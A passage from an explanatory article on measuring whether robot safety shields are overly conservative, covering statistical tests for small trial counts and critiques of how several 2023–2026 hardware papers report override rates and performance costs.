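The widest margin halved the collisions, doubled the time the shield was active and reduced speed by 28%. The rise in collisions from 19 to 22 is probably due to chance, because with 100 trials each figure is uncertain by seven or eight points. In the same simulated conditions, a version without the disturbance estimate was active 62% of the time, about as often as the full shield, but it succeeded in 40 trials, compared with 91 for the full shield, and ran out of time in 25.

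### Sensor noise in a guide robot

Noise can also change which shield looks best. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot built to lead a person by a rigid harness. Its policy chooses among a few steps and turns. For each action, the shield predicts where the robot and the person would be a moment later, draws an outline around all these positions, and checks the outline against laser readings. It then removes actions that would hit something or lowers their probability.

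The researchers trained policies with different strengths of shielding and tested them in simulation, both with ideal sensors and with noise on the laser and depth camera. In every shielded test, the shield removed all unsafe actions.

| Simulated | Ideal sensors: episodes without collision | Ideal sensors: collisions per episode | Noisy sensors: episodes without collision | Noisy sensors: collisions per episode |
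|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |
| Shield added after training | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| Trained with a strong shield | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |
| Trained with a mild shield | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |

The policy trained with a strong shield was the best with ideal sensors, but with noisy ones it had more collisions per episode than the unshielded policy. An engineer who had tested only with ideal sensors would have chosen it. The mildly shielded policy did equally well with both kinds of sensor. The unshielded policy, oddly, did better with noise than without, so some of these differences may come from random variation between training runs.

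The table lists only collisions, not how many safe actions the shield removed because of noisy readings, so it can't be used to measure over-blocking. On hardware, a blindfolded user completed three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. This is encouraging, but three routes are few, and overrides weren't counted.

### Episodes, not steps

Neighbouring steps in the invented log are not independent, so its 8,000 steps contain much less information than 8,000 independent steps would. The 95% interval for the per-step override rate of 4.5% is therefore wider than the 4.0% to 5.0% that independent steps would give.

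The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this if it draws whole episodes:

1. Draw 20 episodes at random from the 20 in the log, allowing repeats.
2. Divide their overridden steps by their total steps.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For the invented log, this gives an interval of about 2.4% to 6.6%, more than four times as wide. Most of the spread comes from four episodes with 60 overridden steps each, because a draw may include these episodes once in total or eight times. With only 20 episodes, even this interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

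Episodes can also depend on each other. Ten runs in the same corridor share its width and lighting. In the simulated tests with moving objects from the previous section, Agarwal and Raghunathan ran 624 episodes for each pattern of motion, but these came from only 13 scenes. They therefore averaged the difference between two configurations within each scene and treated the 13 averages as the sample. They then randomly swapped the two configurations within scenes and counted how often the swapped data showed a difference at least as large as the real one. With five scenes there are only 32 ways to swap, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, no matter how many episodes each scene has.

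### Intervals for small counts

In the invented trials, the unshielded robot completed 17 of 20 tasks and the shielded robot 16. A textbook interval for a proportion works badly with such small numbers. For 20 successes in 20 it has a width of zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a success rate *p* in *n* trials, with z = 1.96 for 95%, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

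| Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, so nearly all the uncertainty in a transfer comparison comes from the hardware trials. If the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs and in 16 of 20 real ones, its real success rate could equal the simulated rate or be 30 percentage points lower.

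The shielded robot also touched nothing in its 20 runs. To bound the true contact rate, the engineer asks how high it could be with a 5% chance of seeing no contact:

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%.

A robot that hits something in one run out of eight could therefore still have produced this clean record. The bound is 26% after ten clean runs, like those of the fast policy with the adaptive shield on the ordinary floor, and 63% after the three guide-robot routes. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a contact. Runs in which the robot stalls shouldn't count towards the 299.

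### Paired starts and McNemar's test

An engineer can learn more from a few trials by running the robot with and without the shield from the same starting positions, so that difficult starts affect both conditions. On hardware, the engineer can mark these positions with tape. Running with the shield first in a randomly chosen half of the pairs of runs keeps a draining battery from favouring either condition.

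McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If the shield made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour the trial with the shield or the one without it. For the invented rise in safe successes from 12 to 16 of 20, the test gives these results in the two cases described earlier.

| Invented, 20 paired starts | Safe only with the shield | Safe only without it | Two-sided p-value |
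|---|---|---|---|
| Shield rescued eight runs and spoiled four | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Shield rescued four runs and spoiled none | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |

Neither result would convince a sceptic. Even if every differing pair favours the shield, a two-sided test needs six of them to get below 0.05 (2 ÷ 64, or 0.03). If the true rates were those in the table, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 115 starts in the first case, where the shield spoils some runs, and about 40 in the second, where it only rescues them, although the totals are the same.

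Large effects take far fewer trials to detect. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's trials on a physical arm, the shield cut contacts from 11 of 16 episodes to three of 16. They used no paired test, because the sample was small and a person moved the object by hand. Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test that treats the episodes as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The task completion results are far less conclusive, because the Wilson intervals overlap widely (44% to 86% with the shield and 57% to 93% without it).

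### Testing for equivalence

Finding "no significant drop" in task success doesn't show that a shield leaves performance unharmed, though researchers sometimes report it as if it did. With few trials, only a very large drop would be statistically significant. The invented shield lowered task completion from 17 to 16 of 20, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 15, so those trials can't rule out that the shield makes the robot fail an additional quarter of its tasks.

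Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the two conditions differ by too much until the data show otherwise. The engineer first sets the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 10 percentage points either way. The conditions count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for too large a loss and one for too large a gain.

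The two kinds of test together can give any of four answers:

- significant but not equivalent, so the shield has an effect, and it may be large enough to matter
- equivalent but not significant, so any cost is too small to matter
- both, so the cost is real but small
- neither, so the trials were too few to tell

Agarwal and Raghunathan could not show equivalence for task success within a margin of three points, even with thousands of simulated episodes. They could show it in other comparisons, such as between updating the estimate of the moving object at every step and updating it at every fifth step.

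Showing equivalence on hardware takes many trials. If the robot succeeds about 80% of the time and the shield has no effect on that rate, an 80% chance of showing that the two success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other takes about 270 trials with the shield and 270 without. A margin of three points takes about 3,000 of each. Pairing trials from the same start reduces the number needed if the two outcomes rarely differ. If they differ in one start out of ten, about 90 pairs are enough for the 10-point margin.

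Comparing several shields or margins at once raises the chance that one of them looks different by luck. With ten comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Agarwal and Raghunathan use, corrects for this. It requires the smallest of ten p-values to be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

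The engineer has to choose the equivalence margin before the trials, as Agarwal and Raghunathan did, because afterwards it is always possible to find one wide enough to contain the result. The right margin depends on the robot's job. Three more failed deliveries in every hundred may be acceptable in a warehouse but too many for a robot that hands medicine to patients.

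## Judging a published claim that a shield is not too conservative

Nakamura and colleagues call their shield "not overly conservative", and *Shield-Loco* calls its shield "minimally invasive". A reader can test such a claim by asking whether the published results would look different if the shield had blocked twice as much.

Tabbara and colleagues compared two ways of shielding a robot arm in simulation. The arm had to put a block in a goal region without hitting certain objects. One approach used a single shield for all the objects, and the other used a separate shield for each. Both read exact positions from the simulator.

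| Simulated, 50 scenes | Steps overridden | Task success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shield for all objects | 8.8% | 60% | 46% |
| A separate shield per object | 17.7% | 62% | 48% |

The two set-ups differ by one scene in each of the last two columns. Those columns don't show that one set-up overrode the arm twice as often as the other.

### What each number can hide

Each measure below can look good while a shield over-blocks. The last column gives a second number that would reveal it.

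| Measure | What it shows | How it can hide over-blocking | Second number to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | How often the robot broke the safety rule | A robot that never moves breaks no rule | Safe success |
| Override rate | How often the shield changed the action | It falls if the policy turns timid or stands still | Stalled time and safe success |
| Correction size | How far the shield moved the action | Constant small nudges add up to little | Completion time against unshielded runs |
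| Success | How often the robot finished the task | Shielded runs that finish with a violation still count as successes, and a generous time limit hides delays | Safe failures and completion time |
| Safe success | How often it finished without a violation | Runs the shield rescued can outnumber runs it spoiled | Spoiled runs, counted from paired starts |
| Completion time | How long finished runs took | It leaves out robots that got stuck | Share of runs finished by the time limit |
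| Stalls | How long the robot made no progress | Slow driving and detours don't count | Completion time |
| Over-blocking rate | Share of safe proposed actions overridden | A policy trained with the shield stops proposing what the shield blocks | The same rate for a policy trained without it |
| Detector F1 | How well the shield's verdicts match the labels | A large majority of safe states keeps the score high | Over-blocking rate on the robot's own log |

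The size of a correction is also easier to judge when it is given relative to the robot's action limits. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), about a robot hand that moves objects into target poses, reports the root-mean-square change in the action as a percentage of the largest action allowed. But if the average runs over all steps, a value of 2% could mean a 2% change at every step, or a 20% change at one step in a hundred and none at the others.

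An unchanged success rate can also mean that the shield did nothing useful. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* includes a second simulated policy, which carried a bowl past the battery. Without a shield, it completed 59.4% of its tasks and had near-shorts in 9.4% of episodes. Both figures stayed the same with either of the two fallbacks that change the command least.

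The same caution applies when a robot completes more tasks with one shield than with another. In Agarwal's simulated tests with moving objects, the robot completed 65.2% of tasks with a competing shield and 61.4% with Agarwal's own, a difference too small to be significant. With the competing shield, it also collided in 49.0% of episodes, compared with 27.3% with Agarwal's.

### Hardware papers from 2023 to 2026

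Published hardware evidence ranges from a single video to a few hundred trials. Thumm and colleagues (2023) showed their real arm only on video. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) plotted the path of a soft robotic limb.

The table lists what six papers report for the physical robot. The entries are based on the main text, except for Lin and colleagues' full counts, which are in an appendix.

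| Paper and robot | Trials | Override rate | Unnecessary overrides | Stalls | Unshielded baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone, 2023 | 5 flights per shield | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lin and colleagues, four-legged robot, 2024 | 10 per condition | yes | no | as timeouts | yes |
| Sue and colleagues, soft limb, 2024 | not stated | no | no | no | one plotted path |
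| Nakamura and colleagues, arm with a bag, 2025 | 15 per policy, with and without the shield | no | no | no | yes |
| Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, pouring arm, 2025 | 100 per shield | per pour | yes | no | only for calibration |
| *Shield-Loco*, four-legged robot, 2026 | not stated | no | no | no | no |

Only Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy counted unnecessary overrides. Counting them was easy because an empty bottle can't spill, so every time the shield stopped one, the override was unnecessary.

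An unshielded baseline doesn't always allow a speed comparison. Lin and colleagues averaged speed over successful trials only, and on the ordinary floor two of their five unshielded policies collided in all ten trials. Those two policies therefore have no unshielded speed to compare with the shielded one. Their collision counts show what the shield prevented, but we can't tell how much it slowed the robot.

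Some hardware tests consist almost entirely of hazards, so they can show that a shield protects the robot but not whether it intervenes needlessly. In *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a person tugged at a four-legged robot from different angles. The paper's safety policy withstood the pulls, while an older policy failed under weaker ones. This tests how well a fallback works once it takes over, but a shield that takes over far too early could use the same fallback.

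*Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) describes two hardware runs. In a cluttered hallway, the command was a constant forward acceleration of 2 m/s², and the shield steered the robot around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a person deliberately steered towards tree trunks. The evidence for safety in the hallway is a plot showing that the barrier value stayed on the safe side throughout. A more cautious shield would have kept that value higher, so over-blocking would have made the plot look better. The hallway robot also had no destination, so we cannot tell whether its final stop was a success or a stall.

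*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a fairer test. A ground robot drove through ten random layouts. With either of two learned shields, its planner completed all ten. The same planner completed at most four without a shield, and the best unshielded planner completed seven. The robot drove at a constant speed and couldn't stop, so over-blocking could appear only as detours or missed goals. The success rate rules out many missed goals, and path lengths would have shown any detours. In one layout, the barrier value dipped slightly below zero without a collision, which the researchers attributed to the extra margin around obstacles. So the robot left the set its shield treated as safe and still had some clearance.

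Comparing shields only with one another does not show how much they all reduce a robot's performance. *Layered Safety* (2026) tested three on a Unitree Go2: one that predicts ahead, one that reacts in real time, and a combination of the two. The researchers scored them for optimality, robustness, success and "welfare", and the combination had the highest success and welfare in every experiment. They did not test the robot without a shield, so the scores don't measure how much even the best shield reduces performance.

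The study of the robot hand usefully plots the share of goals reached against the share of drops on the real hand. Each object has one marker without the shield and one with it. If a shield protects the object by making the hand do less, the marker moves towards fewer drops but also fewer goals. A chart of drops alone would not show the lost goals.

*FAITH* (2026) presents its tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid as qualitative. The paper acknowledges that it reports no safety or harm statistics for the hardware and doesn't quantify the effects of laser-scanner noise, control latency and communication delay. The simulated results can't replace those measurements. Stating these limits is more useful to readers than claiming success without numbers. Some other demonstrations also lack statistics. For example, Oh and colleagues give no success rate for the real Go2's jump across a gap.

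### Shield-Loco on a real Go2

*Shield-Loco* reports "substantial reductions in safety violations with minimal deviation" in simulation and the real world, but the supporting numbers come from simulation. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues compared a simulated walking robot with and without their shield over ten random seeds. They counted the steps at which the robot touched an obstacle and measured the gap between planned and corrected footholds.

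For the hardware tests, the main text shows keyframes from two cluttered scenes and statistics from representative trials, and states that all runs completed successfully. It doesn't give the number of runs or compare them with unshielded ones. The method also assumes that the shape and position of every obstacle are known in advance, so these tests don't measure over-blocking caused by poor sensing.

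The plotted statistics include the size of the correction, which shrank when the shield looked eight footsteps ahead instead of six. In simulation, the same change came with more contacts. With the version of the optimiser that made the smallest corrections, the correction cost fell from 0.008 to 0.006, while contact steps rose from 29.5 to 40.2. The longer horizon took more time to compute, and the robot followed an outdated plan in the meantime. The effect may be smaller on hardware, where the calculation took about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 in that simulation. Without a count of contacts on the real robot, a reader can't tell whether the corrections shrank because the shield became gentler or because it acted later.

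The hardware runs could still have succeeded if this shield had moved twice as many footholds. The correction plot would have changed, but there is no plot for a milder shield to compare it with.

### The latent shield on a Franka arm

Nakamura and colleagues built a shield for failures that are hard to describe in equations. In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of the arm with the bag: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful grasps and 150 of spills. From this model, the shield learned a score for how far the arm was from an unavoidable spill. Fifteen times a second, it predicted the score that would follow the proposed action. If that score was above 0.3, the action passed, and otherwise the shield's own safety policy took over.

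In one sentence, the introduction mentions an F1 score of 0.984 and a 63.6% cut in safety violations. The cut comes from the arm, but the F1 score comes from a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s around a round obstacle, with a different kind of world model and a threshold of zero. The F1 score covers a grid of the car's possible positions and headings, including any that a policy would never visit.

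F1 combines two kinds of error into one number. With safe states as the positive class,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the share of states correctly called safe, FP the share of unsafe states called safe, and FN the share of safe states called unsafe. The published shares are 0.759, 0.003 and 0.021, which give 0.984. The next table keeps the same car and the same 78% of safe states and changes only how much the monitor blocks.

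| Simulated car | Safe states blocked | Unsafe states missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.984 |
| Calculated: blocks twice as many safe states | 5.4% | 1.4% | 0.970 |
| Calculated: blocks five times as many | 13.5% | 1.4% | 0.926 |
| Calculated: blocks nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.876 |

Doubling the over-blocking lowers F1 by only 0.014, which few readers would notice, and a monitor that never blocks anything still scores 0.876. F1 is therefore a weak measure of caution even for the car, and it provides no evidence about the arm.

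The evidence from the arm has two parts. In the first, a person controlled the arm remotely. When the person gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the shield took over and nothing spilled, whereas the same pull without a shield emptied the bag. When the person swung the bag from side to side by its closed end, the shield slowed the movement. When the person lifted it by the open end, the shield did nothing. This last case is direct evidence against over-blocking, but only for one kind of movement. The main text doesn't report the same swing without the shield, so a reader can't tell whether the bag would have spilled at full speed.

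The second part used two diffusion policies. Nakamura and colleagues trained the strong one on 100 careful lifts from the middle of the bag. They trained the weak one on 100 lifts by the closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so nothing fell out. They recorded 15 runs for each policy with and without the shield, excluding missed grasps.

| Measured on hardware, 15 runs each | No shield | Shield |
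|---|---|---|
| Weak policy: runs with a spill | 11 | 4 |
| Strong policy: runs with a spill | 1 | 1 |

The weak policy's results show that the shield protects, and three of the four remaining spills involved only one sweet each. The results don't show whether the arm still lifted the bag, because an arm that held the bag just above the table would also spill nothing. Leaving out missed grasps could also hide over-blocking, if the shield pushed the arm aside before it reached the bag. In a simulated task with blocks, the same researchers did count runs that ended safely but unfinished, and their shield had none in 50.

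The claim that the shield is not overly conservative rests on results from the strong policy. That policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the shield and one without it. It also lifted the bag in all of the first 15 trials in both conditions, which is better evidence than the spills because it makes it unlikely that the shield prevents more than 18% of lifts. Milder over-blocking would not show up in these results, as two invented shields illustrate.

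| Invented, strong policy, 15 lifts each | Mild shield | Cautious shield |
|---|---|---|
| Bags lifted | 15 | 15 |
| Runs with a spill | 1 | 1 |
| Steps overridden | 30 of 2,280 (1.3%) | 900 of 3,150 (29%) |
| Mean time per lift | 10.1 s | 14 s |

The published results would be the same for both. For the weak policy, a more cautious shield would probably have led to fewer spills and so improved the published result.

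The missing count of how often the shield overrode the strong policy would have helped a lot in judging whether the shield is too conservative. That policy spilled in only one of 15 runs without a shield, so nearly every override in its shielded runs would have been unnecessary. Counting the overrides would have needed no extra robot time, because the shield computes its verdict at every step.

The remaining hardware tests used bags and a tablecloth that were new to the shield. The arm replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, so every override was justified. The shield prevented spills with Skittles bags of new colours but failed with Classic and Peanut M&Ms. These tests can reveal missed hazards but not over-blocking. Movements that are rare in the 1,300 recordings would be a better test for over-blocking. When the researchers trained the simulated car's world model without right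 turns, the shield wrongly treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

### The shield on a soft limb

Sue and colleagues tested their shield on a silicone limb with four metal coils inside it. The coils contract when a current heats them and bend the limb to one side. The limb cools only passively, so its movements are hard to predict. The shield had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of upright.

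The shield learns a score by trial and error. Each step in the safe region earns a reward between 0 and 1, with more for states further from the limit, and entering the forbidden region brings a large penalty. With perfect learning, safe states score above zero, and states from which the robot cannot avoid the forbidden region score below zero. The shield allows an action if its score exceeds a threshold, which in theory should be zero, and otherwise takes the highest-scoring action. Raising the threshold makes the shield more cautious.

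The researchers trained the shield in a simulator built from recordings of the limb. The simulator's root-mean-square error was about 15 degrees, half the angle the limb was allowed to bend. On the real limb, they had to raise the threshold to 90, which they say gave "a very conservative filter". They don't claim that the shield is permissive, but they give no number for how cautious it is.

A score threshold can't be interpreted without the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count and therefore affects the highest possible score. Over a long episode, that maximum is close to 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the maximum is about 100, so a threshold of 90 requires a nearly perfect score. If γ is 0.999, the maximum is about 1,000, so the same threshold is lenient.

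The hardware task was a fixed 33-second sequence of movements meant to trace a diamond. A plot shows the unshielded path and the shielded paths, and the shielded paths lie entirely inside the 30-degree circle. A shield that blocked twice as much would have produced a smaller path, also inside the circle. A limb that never bent more than 15 degrees would stay inside it too, while using only a quarter of the permitted area.

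The researchers did measure how caution affected performance in simulation, where a car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden zone and its average return fell as the threshold rose. On the limb, they could have reported the share of the 33 seconds in which the shield acted and the largest angle the limb reached. They could also have measured over-blocking directly by using a smaller diamond. If the limb stays within 20 degrees on that path without a shield, any override there is unnecessary. Leaving the circle during the unshielded test would do no damage, since the researchers already ran the full diamond without a shield.

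### The smallest useful report

A reader can check most claims about caution with four sets of numbers from the physical robot:

1. Runs from the same starting positions with and without the shield, sorted into four outcomes: finished safely, finished with a violation, unfinished but safe, and unfinished with a violation.
2. Overridden steps and total steps, with the threshold or margin in force.
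3. The time each run took, and the time limit for those that never finished.
4. Runs in which nothing the policy does is dangerous, with the number the shield interfered with.

The first set shows how many tasks the shield spoils and whether it protects the robot, so a shield that blocks nothing won't look good. The second and third show milder interference, such as making the arm lift a bag more slowly. The fourth shows over-blocking directly.

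Authors can have good reasons for leaving some of this out, such as the work of labelling. Nakamura and colleagues marked the spills in their recordings by hand and suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this instead. Tabbara and colleagues tried eleven such models on images from a simulated arm. The best recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures. Labels from such a model would be biased against the shield, like those from the digital twin described earlier. The fourth set avoids this problem because harmless runs need no labels.

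Another reason is risk, since a robot that collides in all ten unshielded trials may break if it runs many more. If the experiment can't use a virtual limit or soft obstacles, the unshielded runs may have to use a policy that is already careful, like the strong policy on the Franka arm.

Robot time is the hardest resource to find. Showing that success rates with and without the shield are equal to within 10 percentage points would take 270 trials of each, or 18 hours at two minutes per trial. Römer and colleagues ran 30 attempts per condition, which is more typical. Thirty harmless runs would take an hour, and if the shield interfered with none of them, its true interference rate on that task would very likely be below 10%.
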